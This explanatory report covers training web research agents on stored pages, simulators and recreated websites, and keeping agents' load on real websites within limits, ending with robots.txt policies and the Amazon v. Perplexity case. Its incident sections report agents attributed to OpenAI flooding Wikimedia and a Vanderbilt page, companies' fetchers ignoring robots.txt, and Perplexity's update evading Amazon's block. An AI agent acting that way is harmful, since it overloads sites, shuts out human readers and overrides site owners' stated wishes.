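Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that a good research agent doesn't need live reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter model learned entirely from recordings.

To write the questions, their software searched the web for a wide range of nouns, extracted obscure names from the pages, and linked them into networks of facts. A language model turned each network into a question and then removed the clues that were too specific, which produced 66,000 questions. Existing commercial models attempted questions on the live web, and the team kept about 33,000 good runs for the new model to imitate.

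The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of attempts to make the better one more likely. The new model attempted each task several times, another model scored the attempts, and the software paired the best two with the worst two. After filtering, 21,000 pairs remained.

*OffSeeker*'s comparison table lists the search cost of this training as zero, which leaves out the cost of making the recordings. Each question took 11.2 tool calls on average, so the 33,000 successful runs made about 370,000 calls, before counting failed runs, question writing or the preference attempts. Zhou and colleagues also ran 50 steps of live reinforcement learning, which cost about $350, or 350,000 searches at their price of $1 per 1,000. Collecting the recordings therefore sent at least as much traffic to the web as a short live run. The benefit comes from reuse, because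 anyone can train on the published recordings as often as they like without sending another request.

The same study estimates that other teams spent more than $2,918 on searches for WebExplorer, $4,300 for DeepDive and $360 for ASearcher. The first two figures assume 15 searches per attempt. Zhou and colleagues' own live run made 51,200 attempts (128 tasks per step, 8 attempts per task) and averaged only about 7 searches per attempt. If WebExplorer and DeepDive searched at a similar rate, their main runs would have cost about half the estimates. The estimates leave out exploratory runs, which would raise the true totals.

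Search fees are a weak reason to avoid training on the live web. The 50-step run occupied 64 processors for roughly 17 to 25 hours, and even at $1 per processor-hour, the computing would have cost at least three times as much as the searches. Traffic is a better reason, since $4,300 buys 4.3 million searches and page fetches add more requests. Zhou and colleagues also found that bursts of calls risked hitting rate limits and causing failures.

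OffSeeker roughly matched WebExplorer, an agent of the same size that, unlike OffSeeker, used live reinforcement learning. OffSeeker scored higher on three of the six benchmarks, including GAIA (51.5% against 47.6%), and lower on the other three, including the Chinese version of BrowseComp (26.6% against 31.8%).

Comparing the same model before and after a training stage is more informative. On Chinese BrowseComp, reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3% to 44.1%, but lowered DeepDive's from 15.7% to 15.1%. OffSeeker's preference stage added 2.4 points. So imitation can produce a capable small agent, but training on the agent's own new attempts sometimes improves it a great deal. A developer can let the agent make those attempts on stored pages.

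### Training on a snapshot, then searching live

In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (June 2026), Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues had their agent search a ClueWeb22 snapshot throughout reinforcement learning and switch to live Serper results only for the test. The training questions were synthetic and came from the same snapshot.

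The study's main idea is to reuse questions of the kind that OpenWebRL discarded, on which all attempts succeed or all fail. Coelho and colleagues returned these questions to the pool and tried them again after the model had changed. By the end of training, about three quarters of the useful groups of attempts came from recycled questions. Recycling repeats many searches that produced no benefit the first time, which would add load to websites if done on the live web but adds none on a snapshot.

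The run used 10,000 questions and about 84,500 rollouts. The table shows average accuracy on seven question sets, all with live search.

| Model | Parameters | Training environment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7 billion | Wikipedia copy | 54.2% |
| DeepResearcher | 7 billion | Live web | 61.8% |
| ASearcher | 7 billion | Live web | 66.3% |
| Coelho and colleagues, smaller model | 1.7 billion | ClueWeb22 snapshot | 66.0% |
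| Coelho and colleagues, larger model | 4 billion | ClueWeb22 snapshot | 71.3% |

The agents trained on the snapshot still worked on the live web, and the larger one slightly outscored ASearcher on GAIA, 24.8% to 22.3%. But the table doesn't show that training on a snapshot is as good as training on the live web, because the new agents started from a newer family of models and Coelho and colleagues didn't train the same models on the live web for comparison. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% before any of this training, already above Search-R1's score after training.

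The agent in the experiment also had an easier job than many research agents, because the search tool gave it passages directly and it never had to choose a page to open. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a fetch fails or a page loads only part of its text.

### Simulated search

A simulator has to write results that resemble real ones. *ZeroSearch* found that agents trained with a specially trained 7-billion-parameter simulator performed about as well as agents trained with Google Search, and that agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator performed better. Simulators that were only prompted to act like a search engine did significantly worse. The larger simulators were also better at producing useful or misleading documents on demand, which let the developers make the search results harder to use as training went on.

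This control may explain how training on a simulator can work better than training on a live search engine. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a simulator trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with search engines, terminals, phones and other systems. A developer can tell it to hide the answer or return only part of it, so the agent has to keep looking. On WideSearch, the table-filling benchmark, an agent trained with this simulator reached an F1 score of 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained on a live search engine. The two agents also developed different page-reading habits, so traffic in simulation may not predict traffic in use.

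The agents in *SSRL* generally outperformed Search-R1 and ZeroSearch after switching to real search, and they searched online less. The switch depended on real search results having the same format as the simulated ones. This requirement is easy to meet, and a developer should check it before attributing a poor live result to the simulator.

A simulator's weakness is that it can invent facts. It can write a convincing page about a director who never existed, with nothing to distinguish it from a true one. *SearchGym* avoids this by fixing its invented facts in advance, which keeps the pages consistent with the answers. Its 7-billion-parameter agent beat ASearcher by an average of 10.6% in relative terms across nine benchmarks, which would be about 5 points if ASearcher scored 50%. Neither method can teach an agent much about dead links, slow servers or the odd ways real sites present information.

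### Recreated websites

Agents that click and type need an environment that responds. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* that practising on real sites can disturb other users, violate the sites' policies or be blocked. Their system, VeriEnv, gives screenshots of a site to a coding agent, which writes a replica with its own database, tests it in a browser and fixes the problems it finds.

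VeriEnv also writes a small program for each task to check the result. For example, one task on a copied apartment site is to find the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program looks up the answer in the copy's database, so no language model has to judge whether the agent was right.

The project covered 149 websites and 7,400 tasks. Each site cost an average of $3.60 and took an average of 83.5 minutes. Human reviewers found that about 90% of the functions they tried worked and that 90% of the tasks were possible. The checking programs were correct only 76% of the time. Most of their errors occurred because a reset had filled the database with different data, a problem that re-running the programs can detect and fix. In a set of 136 sites, 39 replicas failed, many because the server wouldn't start or task generation broke down.

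Chae and colleagues trained two small models on successful runs from 97 website copies, then tested them on 220 tasks on real websites that the training had not included. One model's score rose from 13.2% to 20.5%, and the other's from 11.4% to 24.6%, so practice on copies transfers to real sites. Copies may not be the best source of practice, however, because the second model reached 24.1% when trained on a collection of existing data. That collection probably overlapped with the test.

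*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) presents 244 website copies with 12,984 tasks that agents had carried out and automatic checks had accepted. The software records what a site looks like before and after each action, instead of relying only on screenshots. A second agent then inspects the copy without being able to edit it. This separate inspection was useful because the builder's own checks had passed in 219 of 229 reports, yet the inspector found well-supported discrepancies in 39 of the 229.

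The recorded model cost averaged $2.63 per site, which is a lower bound because some calls had no price attached. In an earlier batch of 85 sites, 59 copies passed, 15 original sites blocked the process and 6 copies failed. (Reports for the other 5 were missing.)

A copy that looks right may still not work. In a blind comparison of 14 page states, people preferred WebAnything's version to WebHarbor's human-assisted one in 12 cases and called the other 2 a tie. But WebAnything passed 63.3% of the functional tests on those sites, while WebHarbor passed 76.7%. The functional score matters more for training, because an agent can learn a wrong habit from a button that does nothing.

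Training on 5,856 recorded runs from these copies made a 9-billion-parameter model much better at taking actions, but the result for finding facts was doubtful. The table shows the model's success rates on WebArena-Verified, a separate set of self-hosted sites.

| Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Change something on the site | 10.5% | 42.0% |
| Navigate to a page | 22.2% | 40.7% |
| Retrieve information | 20.8% | 12.0% |
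| All tasks | 16.4% | 29.7% |

Some of the drop in retrieval came from badly formatted answers. When Xie and colleagues ignored formatting in scoring, the trained model's score rose to 32.3%, but they don't report a comparable figure for the original model. Recreated websites are unlikely to replace a snapshot for an agent that mainly looks things up.

Large training runs also need many separate copies, because agents that share a site may delete records that others are looking for. In *WEBSERV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each agent its own isolated server and stored only the differences between the servers. A shopping site then took 28 megabytes of extra storage instead of nearly 7 gigabytes, and started in about 2 seconds instead of 9. One large machine could run more than 200 copies.

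Copying web pages may require permission. Xie and colleagues warn that public access to a page does not imply a right to reproduce its text, images or branding, and Chae and colleagues recommend copying only with permission or using original templates. Copies also go out of date, which matters more for facts than for practice in using forms.

### A decision procedure

The choice depends on which skill the agent has to learn, so a developer should divide the training tasks before choosing an environment.

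1. Start with any task that could change something on a website: sending a message, creating an account, posting, booking or buying. The agent should practise these only on recreated sites with no outside connection. Eight rollouts of one booking task could make eight bookings. OpenWebRL shows that training a browser agent on real sites is possible, but that doesn't make it suitable for these tasks.

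2. Next, identify the tasks that need only search skill, such as splitting up a question, wording a query, comparing sources and deciding when to stop. A snapshot is the best default here, with a simulator as an option for making the search harder. Every question needs an answer that the snapshot supports.

3. Keep live training for skills that depend on current or awkward pages. Examples are following a developing news story, deciding which of two dated pages is current, and finding another source when a site is down. The agent should have tools that only read, and this stage should come after the snapshot training, so that beginners' mistakes don't reach real sites.

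A task can need fresh pages when the agent is in use but not during training. In the question about the boards of seventy companies, the user wants today's directors, but the agent can learn to find directors in filings from one past date, with a list from the same date as the answer key. Grading may even be more accurate this way than in live training. If a director resigned last week and the answer key is a month old, a live agent that correctly reports the change will lose reward.

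The last step is a small live test. A 200-question test adds about 0.2% to the rollouts in a run the size of Coelho and colleagues'. Repeating it every ten steps of a 330-step run would raise that to about 8%, so testing at the start, middle and end is a reasonable compromise. For an agent that gets about half the questions right, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse like ZeroSearch's, but not to detect the 1.88-point advantage that Yan and colleagues measured.

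The test should record requests per task, repeated searches and failed fetches along with accuracy. Repeating a search on a snapshot is free, so an agent trained on one may repeat searches that cost money on the live web, and its accuracy score won't show this. If accuracy is poor, the developer should first check whether live results have the same format as those used in training, then look at failed fetches, and only then consider a short stage of live training on the kinds of question the agent got wrong.

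The right length for that stage is still a guess. *Iris* (2026), a search agent from September, combines the two sources differently. Its developers built questions from the links in a stored web corpus but ran reinforcement learning against live search. None of these studies compares snapshot training plus a short live stage with live training from start to finish. A developer would learn more from that experiment than from another comparison of finished agents from different teams.

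## Keeping the load on websites within limits

An agent trained on stored pages still visits real sites during tests and whenever someone uses the finished product. The load those visits put on a site depends on how many there are, which pages the agent opens, and how fast it opens them.

### What websites experience

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) that bots made about 35% of page views on its sites but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. This traffic consists of requests that miss Wikimedia's regional caches and reach a core data centre, such as those for rarely read pages.

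The two figures suggest that a bot's page view causes about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's (65/35 divided by 35/65). The true ratio could be lower because the 65% covers bots using every access point, according to the slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, and some of those access points, such as interfaces for programs, may not produce page views.

The engineers noticed the imbalance while moving their systems. Only a fraction of the requests reaching the core data centres came from visitors that ran a page's JavaScript, as web browsers do. Bots that operate a full browser also run JavaScript, so this method would miss them, which is one reason to treat 65% as a minimum.

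Heavy bot traffic also leaves websites with less spare capacity for sudden surges in human visitors. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many visitors also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues report that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had already grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers. Research agents that read only text probably contributed little to that growth.

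Newer Wikimedia figures measure other things, so they don't show whether the 65% has changed. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, put unidentified requests at around 33% of traffic to the foundation's APIs, its interfaces for programs. *Wikipedia*, by heise online, describes a recount that found a very large number of bots had passed as human visitors in May and June 2025, so counts of bot page views can be too low.

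The clearest recent example of harm is a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service in May 2026. Anyone can use the service to run complex queries on Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia. The outage lasted almost four days, and at its peak half of all outside queries timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

The engineers' notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describe how scrapers overloaded the database, causing its built-in throttle to reject requests. The throttle made no exception for the internal program that delivers the database's updates, so it rejected those too, with status code 429 ("too many requests"). The database's data fell behind, by more than 20 hours on six servers. The delay then triggered another safeguard, which slowed requests to the main Wikidata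 site.

The engineers set their first limits using a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. The outage continued through the weekend. On Monday they searched the query service's own logs, found a scraper that the sample had missed, and ended the timeouts with a rule against it. The sample may have missed the scraper because a count of requests doesn't show how much work each one causes. A client sending one heavy query a second would appear in the sample only about 28 times an hour.

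Emergency limits also affect people who did nothing wrong. Novaknown reports that the limits in May affected legitimate users, and that a hasty block during an earlier attack shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour. The service was already fragile because it depends on database software abandoned in 2018. A sturdier service might have withstood the same traffic.

AI agents may have contributed to the outage. In October 2026, Wikimedia announced that agents it attributes to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation*. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. The evidence linking these agents to the outage is thin. In its incident report, Wikimedia blames scrapers but does not name OpenAI, and it has not said whether the scraper missing from the sample was OpenAI's. The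 load from the data queries also depends on their timing. For example, 300,000 queries would average nearly one per second if the agents sent them all during the outage, but only about one per minute over six months.

### How much of the load comes from research agents

Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of more than 20% of the web, attributed 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026 to bots, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This count includes bots of every kind. A panellist in IBM's *The web's top user?* noted that scrapers and search engine indexers outnumbered people long before AI agents became common.

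The IBM article describes the 57.5% figure as the bots' share of HTTP requests, not of page requests. If Cloudflare counted every request, bots would have opened far more than 57.5% of the pages, because people's browsers send many more requests per page than text-only bots do.

Cloudflare also divides crawlers by purpose where it can. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that AI training accounted for 52% of these crawlers' requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers with mixed purposes made over 36%. The remaining requests, less than 12%, included search indexing and pages that an assistant fetches for a user. But the mixed group includes some agent traffic, and an agent using an ordinary browser may not appear in this breakdown.

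*Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another security company, counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI crawlers and agents on its network in the third quarter of 2026. Two Meta crawlers made half of them. Agentic browsers, in which a model operates a browser for a user, made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the average monthly total of AI requests that quarter.

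That 0.7% is probably too low for research agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon use separately named bots to retrieve pages for users' questions, and requests from such bots presumably count towards the 25 billion but not the 58.2 million. Traffic from agentic browsers also rose almost fivefold between August and September, from a small base. Without Muse, a personal agent that Meta made fully available on September 22, it rose about threefold.

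The security firm HUMAN also attributes most AI traffic (67.5%) to training crawlers, according to Osmonbekov. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports that AI bots of all kinds made up 13% of web traffic in data from the company 51Degrees. Each firm sees only part of the web and can count only the bots it recognises. Cloudflare and DataDome also sell tools for managing bots, so they benefit when site owners worry about the totals.

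Research agents therefore probably cause a small share of automated traffic today, but one large task can still burden a single site. Fortune's *openai rogue ai agents reached 12 more websites* (2026) describes agents that requested one news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times.

### What a second task does to a small server

Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm allows roughly 4,000 steps per task. If a task used every step to fetch a page from the same site and finished in 10 minutes, the site would receive about 6.7 requests per second. A server with four processor cores, each taking half a second to build a page, can deliver at most 8 pages per second, so this one task would use about 83% of its capacity.

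The site becomes slow before it is full. If readers open one page per second as well, the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals gives an average wait of 2.7 seconds before the server starts on a page. Without the agent, there would be almost no wait. (The formula assumes that page-building times vary randomly. If every page took exactly half a second, the wait would be about half as long.)

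A second task of the same kind raises demand to 14.3 requests per second, and the queue grows by 6.3 requests every second. After 38 seconds, about 240 requests are queued and a new one waits 30 seconds. If visitors' software gives up after 30 seconds, many of the later requests fail, including those from readers. A server that doesn't detect when a visitor leaves will also keep building pages that nobody is waiting for. If the agents' software retries every failed request three times, the two tasks can send up to 53 requests per second.

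The speed of the requests matters more here than their number. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) gives a website owner's report that Amazon's AI search crawler had been reading 117,000 pages a day from his or her philanthropy database, which has 1.5 million pages. Spread evenly, that is 1.4 pages per second, or 17% of the example server's capacity. The research task opens fewer pages in total than this crawler did in an average hour, but puts about five times as much load on the server while it runs.

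### One limiter for each site

An operator can prevent this overload in the fetch layer, the shared software through which all its agents' requests pass. The usual method is a token bucket. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that a model reads.) The bucket holds up to B tokens and gains r new ones per second until it is full. Every request uses one token, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait. Over any period of t seconds, the site receives at most

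requests = B + r × t

With B = 5 and r = 1, an agent can open five pages at once and then one per second. In 10 minutes the site receives at most 605 requests instead of 4,000. The burst is useful because agents often open several search results together.

All subagents have to share one bucket for each site. If each of 300 subagents had its own bucket with these settings, the site could receive 1,500 requests at the start and then 300 per second, which is more than 37 times what the example server can handle. No subagent's log would show a violation, because each subagent would be within its own limit. The same problem occurs when each user's task, each training rollout or each of the operator's machines has a separate limiter. Large companies also need to check for this across departments, because Wikimedia has found that several teams in one company may collect the same data without knowing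 about each other.

The operator also has to decide which web addresses to treat as one site. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* describes a single limit across all Wikimedia sites, so a fetch layer that limits Wikipedia and Wikidata separately could exceed it with their combined requests. Small websites with different owners may also share a server, in which case the fetch layer needs another limit for each server address.

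A fetch layer that controls full browsers should count pages and requests separately. Images and fonts usually come from stored files and take little work for the server to send, but a page can load many of them. If the agent reads only text, the simplest solution is to stop the browser from loading them.

Per-site request limits have little effect on research that spans many sites. In the question about the boards of seventy companies, most sites receive only one or two requests, and the fetch layer can visit all seventy sites at the same time. The limiter slows only tasks that need many pages from the same site.

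### Choosing the limit

If a site publishes a limit, the fetch layer should use it. Wikimedia's 2026 limits for its APIs depend on how well the client identifies itself. A client known only by its network address may make 500 requests an hour, and an authenticated client may make 10,000. The table compares these limits with two other rules, assuming that every request needs a page from the example server.

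| Rule | Pages per second | Time for 4,000 pages | Share of server capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, as in the example | 6.7 | 10 minutes | 83% |
| 10,000 per hour | 2.8 | 24 minutes | 35% |
| One per second | 1 | 67 minutes | 13% |
| After each page, wait ten times as long as it took | 0.18 | 6 hours | 2% |
| 500 per hour | 0.14 | 8 hours | 2% |

A limit that suits Wikimedia can be too high for a small site. One request per second is a reasonable starting point when the operator knows nothing about the server, though this is a judgement rather than a standard. If the agent waits ten times as long as the last page took to download, it slows down when the server does, even if the server never sends an error.

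A cap on simultaneous connections also slows the fetch layer when a server slows down. The average number of requests in progress equals the request rate multiplied by the time each request takes. At one request per second and half a second per page, that average is 0.5. Without a cap, if the server slows to 10 seconds per page, the average rises to 10, which adds to the congestion. With a cap of two, the fetch layer can't start a third request until one finishes, so its rate falls to one request every five seconds.

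MediaWiki recommends at most three simultaneous requests to Wikimedia's APIs. On the example server, three constantly busy connections would occupy three of the four cores, so a small site also needs a limit on the request rate.

These limits can distort training. OpenWebRL, for example, stopped each rollout after 600 seconds. If a rollout spends half that time waiting for the limiter, it may fail and earn no reward even though the agent chose well. The developer can pause the timer while a request waits, or stagger the starts of rollouts for the same task.

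### Waiting after errors

A server that can't keep up may return status code 429, or 503 if a system behind it is overloaded. Either response may include a Retry-After header, which specifies how long the client should wait. The fetch layer should apply that wait to every agent's requests to that server. If only the subagent that received the error stops, the others will keep adding to the load.

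If the header is missing, MediaWiki's advice is to wait at least five seconds or to use exponential back-off, in which the delay doubles after each failure. A version that satisfies both is

wait = 5 seconds × 2ⁿ × (1 + u)

where n is the number of earlier failures and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait is between 5 and 10 seconds, the second between 10 and 20, and the third between 20 and 40.

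The random part prevents clients from retrying at the same time. Suppose 300 independent clients fail at the same moment. If they all wait exactly five seconds, the server receives another 300 requests at once. With the formula, the first retries arrive at an average of 60 per second. If those fail too, later rounds average about 30, then 15, then 7.5 per second, which the example server can just handle. A shared limiter solves this problem among one operator's own agents, but the operator can't control other companies' agents that received the same error.

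Retries can also multiply when several parts of a system make them. If the fetch tool tries a page three times, the subagent calls the tool three times, and the orchestrator gives the job to three subagents in turn, one missing page causes 27 requests. Only the fetch layer should retry, and it should return a clear message to the model that the site is unavailable and that calling the tool again won't help. It should not retry a page that doesn't exist (404) or that the site refuses to provide (403).

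After several failures in a row, the fetch layer should stop all requests to the site for a few minutes and then send a single test request. If the site keeps returning 429, the fetch layer's request limit for that site is too high and should be halved.

### Sharing stored pages

Unlike a limiter, a shared cache in the fetch layer reduces traffic without making anyone wait. A website can't easily provide the same saving with its own cache. Participants at a 2025 Wikimedia developer event discussed whether the foundation could cache everything, and the notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* list several objections. Nobody can predict which page a bot will open next. The source text alone takes up about 500 gigabytes, and finished pages take more. Pages also change, and a small difference in an address creates another item to store.

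The problem with addresses also affects an operator's cache. Links to the same page often differ only in a tracking code, so a cache that requires an exact match will miss many duplicates. Removing known tracking codes helps, but removing too much of the address causes errors. For instance, if the software drops a page number, an agent that asks for the second page of a list gets the first page again and may conclude that the list has ended.

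The savings from caching depend on how often agents repeat a request. ModalSearcher ran six rollouts per task, so its cache could have answered five out of six searches, or 83%, if every rollout had made the same ones. It answered only 18% to 22%, presumably because the rollouts worded their queries differently. Page fetches may overlap more, since different queries can lead to the same page.

How long a cache should keep a page depends on how the page is used. During training, a long lifetime is often an advantage because all rollouts of a task use the same version of the page, which makes it fairer to compare their scores. When a user needs current facts, the cache should return the retrieval time with the text, so that the agent can request a new copy if the text is too old.

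The fetch layer can check whether an old copy is current by sending a conditional request, which asks for the page only if it has changed since a certain time or no longer matches a version label. If nothing has changed, the server replies with status code 304 instead of the page. This saves bandwidth but not always processing, because some servers must build the page before they can tell whether it has changed. On the example server, such a check could still take half a second of a core's time.

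Some sites return an error message such as "please try again later" with status code 200, as if it were the requested page. If the cache keeps that message for a day, every subagent that requests the page will find no answer there. The fetch layer should check for such messages and for unusually short pages, and store them for a few minutes at most. It should never give one user pages fetched through another user's login.

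Some requests also put less load on a site than others. In its robot policy, Wikimedia asks bots to use the ordinary address of an article or an equivalent interface, because its network can cache both, and to request compressed text. Wikimedia also used to suggest that bots stay logged out when using the APIs, which improves caching. Tweed's announcement reversed this advice in 2026 because the foundation now wants to know who is making the requests. He expected the change to have no significant effect on load.

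### Downloads instead of page visits

If an agent needs a large part of a site, a bulk download replaces thousands of requests with a few. Wikimedia publishes its text in files called dumps and, in its robot policy, asks operators to consider them before making live requests. An operator whose agents often read Wikipedia can keep a local copy and make live requests only for pages where recent changes matter.

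Wikipedia's editors and the foundation's staff disagree about how much offering bulk downloads, or dumps, would reduce scraping. In a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues, an editor who writes as HaeB argued that the foundation was partly responsible because it had offered no public dump of images and video for over a decade, even though demand was growing mainly for those. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in dumps, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. According to the notes from the 2025 event, text dumps had likewise not stopped the bots.

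Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different operators. Publishing a dump won't change the behaviour of a company that never looks for one, but a careful operator can use a dump only if it exists. Slow, polite requests are not always a practical substitute. Wikimedia's Finnish chapter described downloading a petabyte of media files as a three-month project. In April 2025 the robot policy limited downloads of such files to 25 megabits per second, and at that speed a petabyte takes about ten years.

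For smaller amounts of data, an API is usually better than web pages because it returns the facts without the layout, and one call may replace several page visits. But as the Wikidata outage shows, a single complex query can put much more load on a server than a page request. The fetch layer should therefore have a separate, lower limit for queries that need a lot of database work. Some sites also sell high-volume access.

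### A budget for each task

A rate limiter controls how fast an agent sends requests but not how many it sends. At one request per second, an agent stuck in a loop can still open 86,400 pages on one site in a day. Each task therefore needs a page budget for every site, enforced by the fetch layer and shared by all subagents. The operator can base this budget on earlier tasks. If successful tasks rarely needed more than 80 pages from one site, a budget of 160 leaves room for unusual cases. A task that needs 4,000 pages can wait for a person to approve it, or use a bulk download instead.

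When the budget runs out, the fetch layer should return a message explaining this and suggesting that the agent finish with the pages already collected. An unexplained error would look like a technical fault, and the agent would be likely to try again.

A separate count for each page would catch repetition much earlier. In the Vanderbilt case, the agents' queries for crime data appeared in the university's public log, so the full addresses they requested probably differed. An ordinary cache would then have treated most of the requests as new. A counter that ignores everything after the question mark in an address could have raised an alarm after the first hundred requests.

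The fetch layer must also check how many page visits a single incoming request can cause. In January 2025 the security researcher Benjamin Flesch described a flaw in an interface to ChatGPT's crawler. One request could contain a long list of addresses, and the crawler would visit each one, even if they all led to the same website. An attacker with a slow connection could have used OpenAI's servers to overwhelm another website. Flesch said at the time that he had reported the problem to OpenAI and received no reply. Limiting the list's length would have reduced the danger, but an attacker could still have sent many short lists. A limiter for each destination, shared by all incoming requests, would have capped the traffic to the victim either way.

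## Getting permission and identifying the agent

A website's owner may not want agents to visit even if the site has plenty of spare capacity. The owner may earn money from readers who see advertisements, or may object to programs acting inside customers' accounts. Owners state their wishes in robots.txt and their terms of service, and enforce some of them by blocking visitors. The agent's operator has to find out what the owner wants, decide whether it applies to an agent, and identify the agent to the site.

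### What robots.txt can express

The robots.txt file is plain text at a fixed address on each site. An invented example shows most of what it can do:

```
User-agent: ExampleTrainingBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/help
Crawl-delay: 10
```

A bot looks for the group of rules that carries its own name. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. ExampleTrainingBot may not fetch anything here, while every other bot may fetch anything except the search pages and the members' area. The help page inside that area stays open because the more specific rule takes precedence. The last line specifies ten seconds between requests, but it is an unofficial addition that some bots ignore.

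A robots.txt file cannot stop a visitor, and the formal standard, published in 2022 after almost three decades of informal use, says that the rules do not authorise access. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the major search engines have followed robots.txt consistently, while scrapers that want as much data as possible often ignore it. Both sides gain when a search engine sends readers back to the sites it visits, so search engines have a reason to cooperate that scrapers lack.

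Robots.txt suits agents poorly because it was designed for simpler programs that fetch pages and follow links. A site owner can use it to block an address, but not to let an agent read a page while forbidding it to press a button there, or to require a person to confirm a booking. For research agents that only read, the bigger problem is that the rules identify agents by name. An agent that operates an ordinary browser may give no name that a rule could match. The owner also can't open a page to assistants answering a user's question and close it to crawlers collecting training data, unless the operator uses a different name for each and the owner knows both.

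### When a user asks for the page

The largest dispute over robots.txt concerns user-triggered fetches, in which an assistant retrieves a page because a person asked it something. The main AI companies follow robots.txt for their training crawlers, according to their own documentation for site owners, but at the end of 2025 their policies on user-triggered fetches differed:

| Company | Name the visitor gives | Stated policy on robots.txt |
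|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | May not apply, because a user started the visit |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | May bypass it, for the same reason |
| Google | Several user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignore it |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it |

Companies whose agents don't follow robots.txt argue that the agent stands in for a person with a browser. They say that browsers have never checked the file, and that a person who may open a page should be free to choose the software that opens it. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser, has compared its shopping assistant to Apple's Safari filling in an address at checkout, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

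Site owners answer that they bear the cost of automated load and lose the human readers who used to come with the traffic. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and that outside agents bypass its advertisements and sponsored listings. Perplexity argued in its own favour that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising, but the absence of human viewers is also what the site owner loses.

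How much an owner loses depends on the site. Marro and colleagues expect shops, government portals and research archives to benefit from well-behaved agents, because their value lies in the information or service they deliver. Sites that depend on advertising can lose revenue even when an agent behaves perfectly. In the question about the boards of seventy companies, each company presumably wants people to know who its directors are and loses nothing when an agent reads the list, but a business magazine that compiled the same names loses a reader.

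The argument that an agent stands in for its user is convincing for one page but gets weaker as the number of pages grows. Nobody with a browser opens 4,000 pages in ten minutes, so an agent swarm that does so isn't replacing a person's visits. The argument doesn't apply to training, where no user is waiting for an answer, as in OpenWebRL's 54,000 rollouts. A company that ignores robots.txt when its agents act for users therefore still has no reason to ignore it in training runs and tests.

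### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known lawsuit about this question concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon inside the user's account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click.

Amazon first warned Perplexity, then blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, the technical traits by which a site recognises a piece of software. Perplexity responded with an update that evaded the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon then sent a cease-and-desist letter, and in November 2025 it sued. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) gives both sides' opening positions. Amazon called the visits trespass and said that using code instead of a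 lockpick did not make them lawful. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying by a large company that wanted to block innovation.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon while the case went on. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order about a week later, before it took effect.

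On August 4 the appeals court threw out the order. The federal law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or company. They reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant is only a tool and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. According to an earlier brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that reading would also discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

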